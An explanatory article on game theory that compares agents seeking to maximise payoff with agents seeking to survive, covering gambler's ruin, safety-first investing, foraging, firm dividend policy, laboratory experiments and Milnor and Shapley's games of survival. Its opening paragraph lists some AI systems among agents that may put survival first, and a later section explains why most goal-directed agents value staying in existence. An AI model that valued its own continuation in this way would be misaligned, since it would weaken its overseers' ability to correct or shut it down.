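# Playing to survive or playing for payoff: how an agent's goal changes conflict and bargaining

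## What it means to have survival as a goal

Game theory is the mathematical study of choices whose results depend partly on what other agents choose. Most of its models assume that each agent, or player, tries to maximize the average amount it gets of something, such as money, territory, points or offspring. Some agents instead care most about surviving. This may be true of a gambler down to the last few chips, a firm close to bankruptcy, a state that fears conquest and some AI systems. An agent's goal affects the risks it takes, the way it fights and the settlements it will accept.

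A *payoff-maximiser* is an agent that maximises the expected (probability-weighted average) amount of some resource or score. A *survival-seeker*, sometimes called an "existential" player, maximises its probability of staying in the game. *Ruin* is a player's permanent removal from the game.

Suppose an agent holds 100 units of a resource and is eliminated if it has none left. It can take a sure gain of 5 units, or make a bet that leaves it with 150 units with 90% probability and nothing otherwise. The payoff-maximiser bets, because the bet leaves it with 0.9 × 150 = 135 units on average, compared with 105 from the sure gain. The survival-seeker takes the sure gain, because it guarantees survival and the bet gives only a 90% chance. If each agent faces this choice ten times, with the amounts scaled to what it holds each time, the survival-seeker finishes with about 163 units. The payoff-maximiser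 averages about 2,011 units, but this average combines a 35% chance of winning every bet and finishing with nearly 5,800 units with a 65% chance of being eliminated.

Herding households face a choice between protecting their survival and maximising their wealth. Stanford News (2020), reporting on research at Stanford University and the Santa Fe Institute, gave the example of a family that keeps drought-tolerant camels alongside its more productive goats. The mixed herd may help the household survive a rare, severe water shortage even if it does not maximise long-run wealth.

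### Payoffs, utilities and equilibria

A *payoff* is the number that a model attaches to an outcome for a given player. *Utility* is a number that expresses how highly the player ranks the outcome, and it need not rise in step with money or any other resource. *Expected utility* is the average of the utilities of the possible outcomes, each weighted by its probability. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, who founded game theory as a mathematical discipline in the 1940s, proved that if an agent's ranking of gambles satisfies certain consistency conditions, some utility function exists whose expected value reproduces the whole ranking. Chichilnisky (2002), in *Catastrophical Risk*, writes the result as

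W(x) = ∫ u(x(s)) dμ(s),

where x(s) is what the gamble x yields in state of the world s, u is the utility of that yield, and μ gives the weight of each state. The theory has its critics. Machina, in *Choice Under Uncertainty*, described a field in flux, with challenges to the standard model from inside and outside economics. It remains the usual starting point, and the theorem places no restriction on what the agent cares about.

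The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Game Theory* describes a traveller who must cross a river by one of three bridges. The first is safe, falling rocks kill 10% of those who use the second, and cobras kill 20% of those who use the third. If the safe bridge lies a day's hike upstream, the traveller has to weigh the hike against the rocks. A payoff-maximiser can do this only by attaching a finite loss, K, to ruin (here, death), in the units of its payoff. This loss is its *cost of ruin*. It makes the hike if doing so reduces its payoff by less than 0.1 × K. A survival-seeker makes the hike however long it is, provided the path is safe.

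In the encyclopedia's next version, the traveller is a fugitive, and an armed pursuer chooses a bridge and waits at its far end. If the fugitive crosses that bridge, the fugitive dies. Otherwise the only danger is from the rocks or the cobras. Going straight to the safe bridge is now a mistake because the pursuer will expect it, as she would any other predictable choice.

The solution is for each side to randomise. Suppose that the fugitive cares only about living and the pursuer only about preventing it. The game is then *zero-sum*: whatever one side gains, the other loses. The fugitive does best to use the safe bridge with probability 36/121, the rocky one with probability 40/121 and the cobra bridge with probability 45/121. The pursuer waits at the same three bridges with probabilities 49/121, 41/121 and 31/121. The fugitive uses the most dangerous bridge most often because the pursuer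 guards it least. Against the pursuer's mixture, every bridge gives the fugitive the same chance of survival, 72/121 or about 60%. Against the fugitive's mixture, every post gives the pursuer the same chance of a kill. Neither can do better by switching alone, so the two strategies form a *Nash equilibrium*. *The rarer-sex effect*, a paper on games in biology, presents this concept as a generalisation of the idea of an optimal strategy. The survival chance of about 60% is the *minimax value* of the game, the lowest to which the pursuer can hold a fugitive who plays well. It is also the highest chance that the fugitive can guarantee, and von Neumann proved that the two numbers coincide in every finite two-player zero-sum game.

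### Four objectives

"Survival matters most" can mean several things, and the differences affect behaviour. Let X be an agent's resources after it acts, and let L be its *survival threshold*, the level below which ruin follows. E[X] is the expected value of X, and P denotes probability.

1. Maximise expected resources: choose the action with the highest E[X].
2. Maximise the probability of survival: choose the action with the highest P(X ≥ L).
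3. Maximise resources under a cap on ruin: choose the highest E[X] among actions for which P(X < L) is at most some limit α.
4. Put survival first and resources second: choose the highest P(X ≥ L), and use E[X] only to break ties. A ranking of this form, in which a second goal counts only between options that tie on the first, is a *lexicographic preference*, after the way a dictionary orders words by their first letter and then by their second.

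The opening example, with two more options added and a cap of α = 5%, separates all four. Ruin leaves the agent with nothing.

| Option | Mean | Chance of survival | Which objective selects it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep 100 | 100 | 100% | Survival probability (tied) |
| Sure gain: 105 | 105 | 100% | Survival probability (tied); survival first, resources second |
| Moderate bet: 120 with probability 0.96, else ruin | 115.2 | 96% | Resources under a 5% cap |
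| Large bet: 150 with probability 0.9, else ruin | 135 | 90% | Expected resources |

An agent that maximises only its survival probability is indifferent between gaining 5 units and gaining none. Few real agents are like that, which is one reason to take the lexicographic version seriously. Over many periods, survival requires X to stay at or above L in every period, because an agent that falls below L in the third period cannot recover in the fourth. In a game of survival, a contest repeated until one player has lost all its resources, the number of periods has no fixed limit.

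### Survival as a utility function

It is tempting to describe the payoff-maximiser as the rational agent of the textbooks and the survival-seeker as a frightened or biased one. This is a mistake. Give survival a utility of 1 and ruin a utility of 0. Expected utility is then

1 × P(X ≥ L) + 0 × P(X < L) = P(X ≥ L),

so an agent that maximises its probability of survival is maximising expected utility, with a utility function that has a single step at L. The particular numbers do not matter so long as survival has the higher one. Everything that game theory proves about expected-utility maximisers, including the existence of equilibria in finite games, applies to survival-seekers too. The fugitive at the river is one. The two agents differ in their utility functions, and each can be perfectly consistent.

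An agent with a capped objective can make choices that no expected-utility maximiser would make. With a 5% cap, it rejects the large bet in the table, which has a 10% chance of ruin, and takes the sure 105. But it prefers a coin toss between the large bet and the sure 105 to the sure 105 itself, because the toss has a mean of 120 and a 5% chance of ruin, which the cap allows. An expected-utility maximiser that ranks the sure gain above the bet must also rank it above any mixture of the two. The capped objective therefore violates *independence*, one of von Neumann and Morgenstern's conditions. The lexicographic objective satisfies independence but violates another of their conditions, *continuity*, because no amount of extra resources can make up for even the smallest loss in survival probability.

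Karni and Schmeidler (1986), in *Self-preservation as a foundation of rational behavior under risk*, asked whether a drive to survive could explain why agents maximise expected utility at all. In the simplest version of the idea, an animal wants only to live through the winter, and its chance of doing so depends on how much food it stores: 50% with 10 units, 80% with 20 and 90% with 30. A sure 20 units gives it an 80% chance, while an even gamble between 10 and 30 gives it (50 + 90)/2 = 70%. The animal should refuse the gamble, although the average amount of food is the same. An economist who watched it choose would infer a utility function for food in which each extra unit is worth less than the last. That function would be the animal's chance of survival at each level of food. Survival chances average across gambles in the same way as expected utilities, so the animal's choices automatically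 satisfy the independence axiom.

This reasoning supports expected utility only for an agent whose sole final aim is to survive. Evolution may or may not have produced such agents, and economists studying the question have proposed other utility functions. Hans-Werner Sinn argued for a logarithmic one in his 2002 Geneva Risk Lecture on the evolution of risk preferences, which cites Karni and Schmeidler's paper.

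### The existential game

The idea of life as a game played for survival comes from biology. In *Evolution and the theory of games*, Lewontin (1961) proposed that the most relevant utility for a population is its probability of surviving one generation. He expected natural populations to follow *maximin* strategies, which make the worst case as good as possible. In his model of a gene with two variants that respond differently to different environments, the best arrangement was for separate populations to carry one variant each. A population that kept both variants would harm the species' prospects, even though individuals with one copy of each had the steadiest fitness.

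The ecologist Lawrence Slobodkin compared evolution to a game in a 1964 essay, *The Strategy of Evolution*, and again with the mathematician Anatol Rapoport in 1974. They described evolution as an existential game, in which the only prize is to go on playing. Unlike a poker player, who can leave the table and spend the winnings, a lineage of organisms has nowhere outside the game to spend anything, so a large population or a rich store of energy is worth having only insofar as it makes extinction less likely. On this view, a lineage succeeds by being able to absorb the next shock. In *The peculiar evolutionary strategy of man* (1983), Slobodkin argued that the timing and size of environmental stresses, and the way organisms minimise their impact, restrict the forms that adaptation can take. He made a partial exception for humans, who can depart radically from those restrictions because they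 rework so much of the information from their senses.

The idea has not held up very well as biology. Tarnita and Traulsen (2025), in *Reconciling ecology and evolutionary game theory or "When not to think cooperation"*, credited Lewontin and Slobodkin with foresight but judged that the early attempts relied on either imprecise verbal analogies or unwieldy mathematics. One imprecision matters here, because maximin and maximum survival probability are different goals. Suppose one strategy gives a population a 90% chance of surviving a wet year and a 50% chance of surviving a dry one, while another gives 70% in both. Maximin favours the second. But if only one year in ten is dry, the first has an overall survival chance of 86%, so a survival-seeker prefers it. Planning for the worst case makes sense against an armed pursuer because the pursuer is trying to bring it about, which is not true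 of the weather.

Van Valen (1980), in *Evolution as a Zero-Sum Game for Energy*, raised a more basic objection. He argued that avoiding extinction is roughly what remains of the picture when growth is ignored. Over short periods, natural selection favours whatever maximises the expected energy available for growth and reproduction, and extinction matters more only over long periods. The two pressures often conflict, and short-term gains keep eroding the adaptations that favour bare survival. Some species even live by colonising a site, dying out there and moving on. He also disputed who the opponent is, arguing that organisms play against one another for a limited supply of energy and that the physical environment usually just sets the conditions.

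Later mainstream work also stopped using survival as the payoff. In 1973 John Maynard Smith and George Price treated the individual animal's fitness as its payoff instead. *Evolutionarily stable strategy analysis and its links to demography and genetics* credits this step with bringing game theory to biologists' wider attention. In their best-known model, two males contest a prize worth b. A "hawk" fights until death or serious injury, which counts as a finite loss c, like K, and c is larger than b. A "dove" backs down from a hawk and loses nothing. Two hawks average (b − c)/2 each, a hawk takes the whole of b from a dove, and two doves average b/2. The population settles where hawks and doves do equally well, at a hawk share of b/c. With b = 2 and c = 10, a fifth of the males are hawks. Selection therefore maintains animals that risk death for a prize when they could safely walk away, which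 no survival-seeker would do.

The existential game is therefore doubtful as a general account of what evolution maximises. But it still clearly defines a player who values resources only as protection against ruin, even if no organism fits that definition.

### Survival as an end and as a means

Almost any agent with plans has some reason to stay in existence. Van Valen's own definition of fitness shows why. He wrote it as

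F = ∫ e(t) w(t) dt,

with t running from now into the indefinite future, where e(t) is the energy for growth that a lineage can expect at time t and w(t) is a weight, for which he would have chosen a slow decline. The formula has no term for survival. But an extinct lineage has no energy at any later date, so extinction wipes out the rest of the sum, and a lineage that maximises F will usually avoid it. This is *instrumental survival*: staying in existence because some other goal requires it. A survival-seeker in the strict sense wants survival for itself.

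The value of instrumental survival can be calculated. Suppose a payoff-maximiser expects to earn 10 units in every future period and gives each period 0.9 times the weight of the one before. Counting the next period in full, its future is worth K = 10/(1 − 0.9) = 100 units, so a 10% chance of ruin lowers its expected payoff by 10 units. It will still take the bet from the start of this section, since 135 − 10 = 125 is more than the sure gain of 105. If it expects to earn 40 units a period, K rises to 400, the bet is worth only 135 − 40 = 95, and the agent takes the sure gain. The two options are worth the same at K = 300. Above that, a payoff-maximiser makes the same choice as a survival-seeker, so nobody could tell the two apart from this decision alone.

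A payoff-maximiser and a survival-seeker choose differently when survival stops being useful. A payoff-maximiser will accept its own ruin if that serves its goal better than survival would, as when a parent dies to save its young. It also loses its reason for caution as its prospects run out. In the last period in which it can earn anything, K falls to zero and it takes the bet with the higher mean. A survival-seeker still refuses that bet if it expects to go on existing afterwards, even with no further payoff to gain.

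## How a survival threshold changes the risks an agent takes

When an agent plays against chance alone, its survival depends on the odds, how much it risks at a time, and how far it is above or below its survival threshold. Blaise Pascal posed the oldest problem of this kind, now called *gambler's ruin*, to Pierre de Fermat in 1656, and Christiaan Huygens published a version of it the next year.

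### Gambler's ruin

A gambler starts with i coins and bets one coin at a time, winning each bet with probability p and losing it with probability q = 1 − p. Play stops when the gambler holds N coins or none. Let h(i) be the chance of reaching N. After one bet the gambler has either i + 1 coins or i − 1, so

h(i) = p·h(i + 1) + q·h(i − 1), with h(0) = 0 and h(N) = 1.

Writing the left side as p·h(i) + q·h(i) and collecting terms gives

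h(i + 1) − h(i) = (q/p) × [h(i) − h(i − 1)].

Each extra coin therefore raises the chance of success by q/p times as much as the coin before it. These increases form a geometric series that must add up to 1 over all N coins, so

h(i) = [1 − (q/p)^i] / [1 − (q/p)^N].

With fair bets, an agent holding i coins reaches N coins before running out with probability h(i) = i/N, so each extra coin raises that probability by the same amount. Play reaches one of these two limits with probability 1, so the chance of ruin is 1 − h(i).

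Suppose the gambler has 10 coins, wants 20 and wins 45% of its bets. Then q/p is about 1.22, and the formula gives a 12% chance of success if it bets one coin at a time. Betting two coins at a time is equivalent to starting with 5 coins, wanting 10 and betting one at a time, which gives a 27% chance. Staking all 10 coins at once gives a 45% chance. If the gambler wins 55% of its bets, smaller bets give it a better chance of success.

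| Stake per bet | Chance of reaching 20 at p = 0.45 | Chance of reaching 20 at p = 0.55 | Average total staked |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 coin | 12% | 88% | 76 coins |
| 2 coins | 27% | 73% | 46 coins |
| 5 coins | 40% | 60% | 20 coins |
| 10 coins | 45% | 55% | 10 coins |

The last column explains the reversal. At p = 0.45 the gambler loses an average of 0.1 coin for every coin it stakes. It finishes with either 20 coins or none, so its average final holding is 20 times its chance of success:

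20 × h = 10 − 0.1 × (average total staked).

At these bad odds, a gambler that bets one coin at a time stakes about 76 coins in total before play ends and loses 7.6 coins on average, while the single large bet loses only 1 on average. At p = 0.55, each coin staked gains 0.1 coin on average, so the gambler does best by staking as many coins as it can before play ends, which small bets allow.

In their 1965 book *How to Gamble If You Must*, Lester Dubins and Leonard Savage studied *bold play*, a strategy in which the gambler always stakes everything, or just enough to reach the target if that is less. Schweinsberg, in *Improving on bold play when the gambler is restricted*, credits them with showing that no strategy gives a better chance of reaching the target when each bet wins less than half the time. For example, a gambler with 5 coins, a target of 20 and a 45% chance of winning each bet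 would stake 5 and then 10. This succeeds 20% of the time, against 3% for single-coin bets. With 15 coins, the gambler would stake only the 5 needed. Sheldon Ross showed that when bets are favourable and must be in whole coins, staking one coin each time is best.

These results depend on the odds staying fixed. Dubins later found that bold play is not always best, even in an unfavourable game, if the chance of winning varies with the gambler's fortune. The same formula applies when two players bet against each other until one holds all N coins, but both may influence the size of the stakes.

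### Reaching a target and avoiding ruin

The gambler in this example wants to reach 20 coins before running out. An agent that wants only to avoid running out should not bet at all if it has the choice. It survives for certain if it keeps its 10 coins, whereas bold play at p = 0.45 ruins it 55% of the time. It should refuse even favourable bets, because if it makes single-coin bets at p = 0.55 and never stops, its chance of eventual ruin is (0.45/0.55)^10, or about 13%. A payoff-maximiser may take the favourable bets, but neither agent has a reason to take unfavourable ones unless it needs to reach a target.

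Sometimes an agent's survival threshold is above what it has. Suppose it has 10 coins and will be eliminated unless it holds 20 by nightfall to pay for food or settle a debt. Abstaining means certain ruin, so a survival-seeker plays boldly and takes the bet however bad the odds. A payoff-maximiser may do the same, but only if the chance of avoiding ruin is worth the expected loss. If its leftover coins still count towards its payoff, staking all 10 at p = 0.45 loses it 1 coin on average and gives it a 45% chance of avoiding its cost of ruin, K, so it bets if K is more than about 2.2 coins. At a win probability of 1%, it would lose 9.8 coins on average and would bet only if K exceeded 980.

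In the earlier choice between a sure gain and two bets, the survival-seeker took the sure 105 units because its threshold was near zero. If it needs 110 units to survive, it takes the 96% chance of 120 instead, and if it needs 130, it takes the 90% chance of 150. Political leaders who expect to lose office under any peace on offer may gamble on continued war for a similar reason. A survival-seeker is therefore cautious only when a safe option keeps it above its threshold, and takes risks when no safe option does.

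### Safety-first choice and the hungry forager

The economist A. D. Roy turned this into a rule for investors in 1952, in a paper called *Safety First and the Holding of Assets*. Roy's investor fears a return below some disaster level L and chooses the assets that make such a return least likely. If the investor knows only the mean μ and standard deviation σ of each option, it cannot calculate the exact chance of disaster, but Chebyshev's inequality puts an upper limit on it:

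P(X < L) ≤ σ² / (μ − L)², when μ is greater than L.

The investor minimises this limit by choosing the option with the highest (μ − L)/σ, the number of standard deviations between the average result and disaster. If returns are normally distributed, this choice also minimises the exact probability of disaster.

Suppose one investment has a mean of 110 and a standard deviation of 10, and another has a mean of 130 and a standard deviation of 30. If disaster begins at 90, the first mean is 2 standard deviations above that level and the second is 1.33 above it, so an investor trying to avoid disaster chooses the first investment. If returns are normally distributed, its chance of disaster is about 2%, against 9% for the other. If disaster begins at 105, the distances are 0.5 and 0.83 standard deviations, and the investor switches to the more variable investment. The two are equally safe when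 disaster begins at 100.

When two options have the same mean, the rule reduces to choosing the less variable one if the mean is above L and the more variable one if it is below. Biologists call this the *energy-budget rule*. An animal should avoid risk when its average food intake will meet its needs and seek risk when it will not. For example, a bird may need to eat enough seeds before dusk to survive the night. One patch always yields 25 seeds, and another yields 10 or 40 with equal probability. The variable patch gives the bird a 50% chance of survival whether it needs 20 seeds or 30. The steady patch guarantees survival if it needs 20 and starvation if it needs 30.

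Caraco and colleagues opened this line of research with yellow-eyed juncos, which are small seed-eating birds. *Irrational risk aversion in an ant* recounts that they offered the birds two feeders with the same average number of seeds, one fixed and one variable. The juncos preferred the fixed feeder when they had energy to spare and the variable one when they were running short. The article also reports a later correction by Lim and colleagues, who argued that animals should become indifferent to risk at both extremes of need, where the choice doesn't affect whether they survive. In the example of the two patches, a bird that needs 5 seeds will survive in either patch, and a bird that needs 45 will die in either.

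Later tests have given the rule less support. *A marker of biological ageing predicts adult risk preference in European starlings* describes an extensive literature that supports it only weakly. In *Risk preferences depend on environmental richness in rats performing a patch-foraging task*, rats avoided variable patches when the journey between patches was short, and spent equal time in variable and standard patches when it was long. The change was in the predicted direction, but the rats did not come to prefer the variable patches. In *Motivational State and Reward Content Determine Choice Behavior under Risk in Mice*, mice did the opposite of what the rule predicts. They were indifferent to risk when they had free access to food and water, and avoided it when deprived of either.

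The mouse result counts against the rule only if deprivation gave the mice a negative energy budget, a caveat included in the article. A hungry mouse may still expect to survive on the steady option, and a mouse that seeks to survive would then choose it. A fair test has to establish that the steady option leads to starvation, which is much harder to arrange than hunger. Still, the evidence shows that need alone does not reliably make animals take risks.

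### A firm that lives on a cash reserve

Animals and gamblers spend their resources to stay in the game. A firm also exists to pay its owners, and every payment leaves it with less protection against losses. Consider a firm with a cash reserve x that fails when the reserve reaches zero. Its earnings average m a year, with variance s², and arrive as a continuous random flow. If it pays nothing out, its probability of eventual ruin, R(x), satisfies

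m·R′(x) + (s²/2)·R″(x) = 0, with R(0) = 1 and R falling to 0 as x grows.

This equation has the same meaning as the one for the gambler: the chance of ruin now equals its average value a moment later. For positive m, the solution is

R(x) = exp(−2mx/s²).

With m = 1 and s² = 10, a reserve of 10 gives a 13.5% chance of eventual ruin. Doubling the reserve squares that probability, so a reserve of 20 gives 1.8%. The formula also comes close to the gambler's result. A single-coin bet at p = 0.55 has a mean of 0.1 and a variance of 0.99, and both methods give a ruin probability of about 13% for a gambler who has 10 coins and never stops betting.

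*Profit Maximization and the Market Selection Hypothesis* (Dutta and Radner, 1999) gives the corresponding formula for a firm that pays its owners at a steady rate w. It replaces m, the firm's average earnings, with m − w, the part the firm keeps. With a reserve of 10, paying out half of average earnings raises the probability of ruin from 13.5% to 37%. Paying out all of them makes ruin certain. A firm that aims only to survive should pay out nothing and choose the projects with the highest ratio of mean to variance, but then its owners would never receive any money.

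A payoff-maximising firm chooses its payments W to maximise the expected sum of discounted withdrawals,

E[∫ e^(−rt) dW(t)],

where r is the interest rate and the sum stops when the firm fails. Let V(y) be the highest value of this sum that a firm with reserve y can achieve. A dollar paid out now is worth exactly one dollar to the owners, while a dollar kept in the firm is worth V′(y), the amount by which it increases the firm's future value. An extra dollar is worth a lot to a firm close to bankruptcy and less to a firm with a large reserve, so V′(y) falls as the reserve grows. Beyond some level b\*, it is no longer worth keeping another dollar. The best policy is to pay out nothing while the reserve is below b\* and to pay out everything above it.

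This policy makes ruin certain. The reserve can never grow past b\*, and each time it returns there, there is a fixed chance that a run of losses will take it to zero before it gets back to b\*, so the chance of surviving n returns shrinks towards zero as n grows. Dutta and Radner prove that the expected time to failure is finite. Ruin isn't certain for the steady payer with w below m, because its reserve has no ceiling. If it does well early on, its reserve grows so large that it may never fall to zero.

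In the example with m = 1 and s² = 10, an interest rate of 5% gives a ceiling b\* of about 12.5. A firm that starts there lasts 43 years on average. If it never paid anything out, it would have a 92% chance of lasting forever. At 1%, the future matters more, so the ceiling rises to about 28 and the average life to nearly 1,400 years, but ruin is still certain. The payoff-maximiser accepts this because ruin costs a finite amount. A firm at the ceiling is worth m/r, or 20 at the 5% rate, and its owners lose only that if it fails.

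When a payoff-maximising firm can also choose among projects, the risk it takes depends on its reserve. Suppose one project has a mean of 1 and a variance of 10, and another has a mean of 1.5 and a variance of 30. A survival-seeker always chooses the first, which has the higher ratio of mean to variance. Dutta and Radner show that the payoff-maximiser makes the same choice when its reserve is close to zero, but takes the project with the highest mean, whatever its variance, when its reserve reaches b\*. Unlike the gambler who needs 20 coins by nightfall, it has favourable odds and is still above its threshold, so it becomes more careful as its reserve shrinks.

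### Whether markets select payoff-maximisers

Economists have often defended the assumption that firms maximise profit on the grounds that other firms would not survive. Milton Friedman argued in 1953 that competition acts like natural selection, so firms that do not behave as profit-maximisers lose resources and disappear. Armen Alchian had made a more cautious version of this argument in 1950. The argument is hard to defend if a firm that maximises profit is itself certain to fail.

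Majumdar and Radner (1992), in *Survival under Production Uncertainty*, observed that economics concentrates on achieving the best outcome and neglects averting failure. They suggested that a small farmer or a manager might be better described as trying to keep some measure, such as nutrition, above a minimum. In *Economic Survival* (1995), Radner noted that failure is common. Excluding the smallest firms, more than 60% of US manufacturing firms between 1967 and 1982 left their industry within five years of entering it, and almost 80% within ten. The figures don't include the reasons for leaving, and a firm that leaves an industry is not always ruined, but they make it hard to treat failure as too rare to model.

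Dutta and Radner added a capital market to their model and showed that a firm can attract investors without maximising profit. Suppose the best firms could return $1.50 in discounted payments for every dollar invested, but investors require only $1.20. An entrepreneur can then give investors 80% of what a payoff-maximising firm would have paid out and leave the other 20% in the reserve instead of taking it as income. On the day the payoff-maximising firm would have failed, this firm may still have money left. If so, it can start paying out less than it earns, which gives it some chance of lasting forever.

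The share of payoff-maximisers among surviving firms falls towards zero even if new ones start every year, as long as firms that will never fail also keep starting. Suppose ten payoff-maximisers start each year and last 43 years on average. Their number levels off at about 430. If just one firm that will never fail also starts each year, there will be 430 of these after 430 years and 4,300 after 4,300 years.

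The result holds only if some firms are more productive than the market requires, so that they can satisfy investors without maximising profit. Dutta and Radner show that this happens if firms differ enough in their potential returns, or if starting a firm has no unrecoverable cost. The result fails if competitors can copy the most productive firm instantly and without limit, because investors would then fund only payoff-maximisers. Takeovers could also remove managers who hoard too much cash. In practice, time is a more serious limit, because the numbers above describe a process that takes centuries, and few markets keep the same technology and rules for that long.

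The theorem also does not imply that the survivors want to survive. Dutta and Radner do not specify these firms' goals, and a firm that pays out too little through habit or vanity could last just as long. Survival in a market is equally weak evidence of a firm maximising profit and of it valuing survival for its own sake.

### Do people hoard cash to survive?

Oprea (2014), in *Survival versus Profit Maximization in a Dynamic Stochastic Experiment*, tested the withdrawal problem in a laboratory game. Each subject had a cash account that started with 40 points and moved up or down by a fixed amount five times a second, with upward moves slightly more likely. At the start of each period, the subject set a ceiling. Cash above the ceiling went to the subject as earnings, and if the account reached zero, it stayed there until the period ended. Each time the account moved, there was a small, constant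 chance that the period would end and the subject would lose any cash still in the account. This risk gave subjects a reason to take money early, as an interest rate does for a firm. Subjects were told repeatedly in the instructions that only withdrawals counted, and that they kept them even if they went bankrupt. The main sessions lasted 40 periods, so subjects had many chances to learn.

The ceiling that maximised earnings was about 7 points in both main treatments. In the high-survival treatment, subjects who chose this ceiling would usually avoid bankruptcy. In the low-survival treatment, it left the account solvent only 15% of the time, so earning more conflicted with surviving longer. Subjects in the high-survival treatment moved decisively towards the best ceiling. Those in the low-survival treatment set theirs too high and lost expected earnings, and they kept doing so as they gained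 experience.

Ordinary risk aversion predicts the opposite behavior. Oprea's supplement to the article separates the risk of bankruptcy from the risk to earnings. Cash in the account protects the firm from bankruptcy, but losses or the random end of the period can wipe it out before the subject withdraws it. Withdrawn cash is safe, so an extremely risk-averse subject would set a ceiling of zero, take all 40 points at once and go bankrupt for certain. Oprea calculated the best ceiling for subjects with the utility function U(x) = 1 − e^(−x/R), where a lower R means stronger risk aversion.

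| Treatment | R = 1 | R = 30 | R = 60 | R = 90 | R = 1,000 (almost risk-neutral) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low survival | 0 | 2 | 4 | 6 | 7 |
| High survival | 0 | 6 | 7 | 7 | 7 |

Risk aversion explains the results poorly. It would lower the ceiling in both treatments, and more so in the low-survival treatment, where subjects actually set theirs too high. The median subject could have earned more on average, with less variation, by lowering the ceiling to the optimum. Loss aversion, a tendency to weigh losses more heavily than equal gains, also explains the results poorly, because bankruptcy took away nothing that subjects had already withdrawn.

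Oprea also tested whether more feedback would stop the hoarding. In one version, 23 subjects set a single ceiling for four separate accounts. At the best ceiling of about 10.8, each account had a 33% chance of survival, but the chance that at least one of the four would survive was 80%. By the last tenth of the periods, the median ceiling was 23, more than twice the optimum. Among 11 subjects with one account, it was 24.5, a difference that was not statistically significant. The groups were small, but the pattern matches the main experiment.

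Another 159 subjects played a version in which they could pause and change the ceiling at any time. In treatments where the best policy let 88% of accounts survive, median ceilings settled near the optimum, whether it was about 11 or about 22. In treatments where the best policy let only about a third survive, median ceilings stayed well above the optimum and were about the same for both optima. Subjects in this version might have avoided bankruptcy because it left them with nothing to do. The main design rules out that explanation, because subjects there made no further decisions during a period whether they survived or not.

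People in this experiment hoarded cash to survive even when it cost them money. That does not make them strict survival-seekers, who would have set the ceiling as high as possible and withdrawn nothing. Oprea attributes the hoarding to a mistaken association between surviving and earning. This explanation fits the evidence better than a deliberate trade of money for survival, which should have produced different ceilings when the optimum doubled. The habit may come from life outside the laboratory, where a bankrupt firm does not usually get a fresh start. In the experiment, bankruptcy lasted only until the next period, when everyone started again with 40 points.

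In *Selection Pressure in Repeated Contests*, Duffy, Holdahl and colleagues (2026) made survival depend on other people, whereas chance was the only threat in Oprea's experiment. In each round, four players had 100 points each and invested some of them for a proportional share of a 100-point prize. At random intervals, the player with the lowest payoff in the latest round left the experiment and a newcomer took their place. The survival threshold was therefore the lowest payoff, which the other players could raise or lower.

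If all four players maximise their own payoff in each round, they invest 18.75 points and end the round with 106.25. A player who raises their investment to 25 gets slightly less, about 105.8, but pushes the other three down to 104.3 and so escapes elimination. In theory, the pressure to survive should therefore make players invest more, but Duffy and colleagues found that they invested less. After the first three replacements, average investment was 25.0 when the worst performer had to leave and 27.7 when the departing player was chosen at random. When departures were random, players overinvested erratically, as people in such contests usually do, while those who could be eliminated for performing badly settled near the level that best protected them. Staying in also brought more chances to earn, so even players who cared only about payoff had a reason to try to survive.

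## Contests repeated until one side is ruined

When two gamblers play each other until one is broke, their own choices set the odds of every round, whereas a gambler in a casino faces fixed odds. Earlier writers had solved only special cases of this kind of contest. Milnor and Shapley (1956) developed the general theory in *On Games of Survival*, a RAND Corporation report that appeared in a book the next year.

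### The game of survival

In each round, two players play the same zero-sum game for money. Player 1 chooses a row i of a matrix, Player 2 chooses a column j, and Player 2 pays Player 1 the amount a_ij. If a_ij is negative, Player 1 pays Player 2 instead. The players hold R units in total. If Player 1 holds r units before a round, Player 1 holds r + a_ij after it. The contest ends when one player holds all R units.

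Suppose for now that play is certain to end, and let v(r) be Player 1's chance of winning the contest when both sides play as well as possible. Then

v(r) = val[v(r + a_ij)] for 0 < r < R, with v(r) = 0 for r ≤ 0 and v(r) = 1 for r ≥ R.

Here "val" is the minimax value of a matrix. The equation replaces each payment in the money matrix with Player 1's chance of winning after that payment, then solves the new matrix as an ordinary zero-sum game.

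In matching pennies, each player shows heads or tails. Player 1 wins a coin if the two match and loses one if they differ. Each side does best to randomise equally, so the equation becomes

v(r) = ½v(r + 1) + ½v(r − 1).

This is the gambler's equation for fair bets. Its solution is v(r) = r/R, so a player with 5 of the 10 coins wins half the time.

### What a stalemate is worth

Some contests can go on forever without either player being ruined, an outcome called *double survival*. Milnor and Shapley noted that "to save oneself and to destroy one's opponent are somewhat different objectives". They gave Player 1 a payoff of 1 for ruining its opponent, 0 for being ruined and Q for double survival, where Q lies between 0 and 1. Player 2 receives 1 minus Player 1's payoff. If Q = 1, Player 1 gets the full payoff as long as it avoids ruin, but if Q = 0, it has to ruin Player 2 to get anything.

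One example adds a third row to matching pennies, and choosing that row lets Player 1 pass. If Player 1 passes, no money changes hands in that round.

| | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| Heads | +1 | −1 |
| Tails | −1 | +1 |
| Pass | 0 | 0 |

The right strategy now depends on Q. With 5 of the 10 coins, Player 1 should play as follows.

| Payoff for double survival (Q) | Best plan for Player 1 | Value of the contest |
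|---|---|---|
| 0 | Never pass | 0.50 |
| 0.5 | Bet until one coin is left, then pass forever | 0.72 |
| 1 | Always pass | 1.00 |

With Q = 0.5, Player 1 reaches 10 coins before falling to one in 4/9 of contests. In the other 5/9, it stops betting and accepts a stalemate worth 0.5, so its average payoff is 4/9 + 5/9 × 0.5 = 0.72. The option to pass guarantees success for a player that wants only to survive but doesn't help one that wants to destroy its opponent.

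The effect of Q can be large even when both players have the same options. Another of Milnor and Shapley's matrices is symmetric between them:

| | Column 1 | Column 2 | Column 3 | Column 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Row 1 | 0 | 0 | 2 | −1 |
| Row 2 | 0 | 0 | −1 | 2 |
| Row 3 | 1 | −2 | 0 | 0 |
| Row 4 | −2 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

If Player 1 randomises equally between rows 1 and 2, each round either moves no money or gives it a favourable bet, with an even chance of winning 2 or losing 1. Player 2 can protect itself in the same way with columns 1 and 2. If both do this, no money ever moves. Suppose each player has 5 units and Q = 0. Player 1 then has to attack, and against a good defence it can do so only by taking bets with an even chance of winning 1 or losing 2. It wins all 10 units about 8% of the time. If Q = 1 and the players' resources and moves stay the same, Player 2 has to attack instead,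 and Player 1 survives about 92% of the time.

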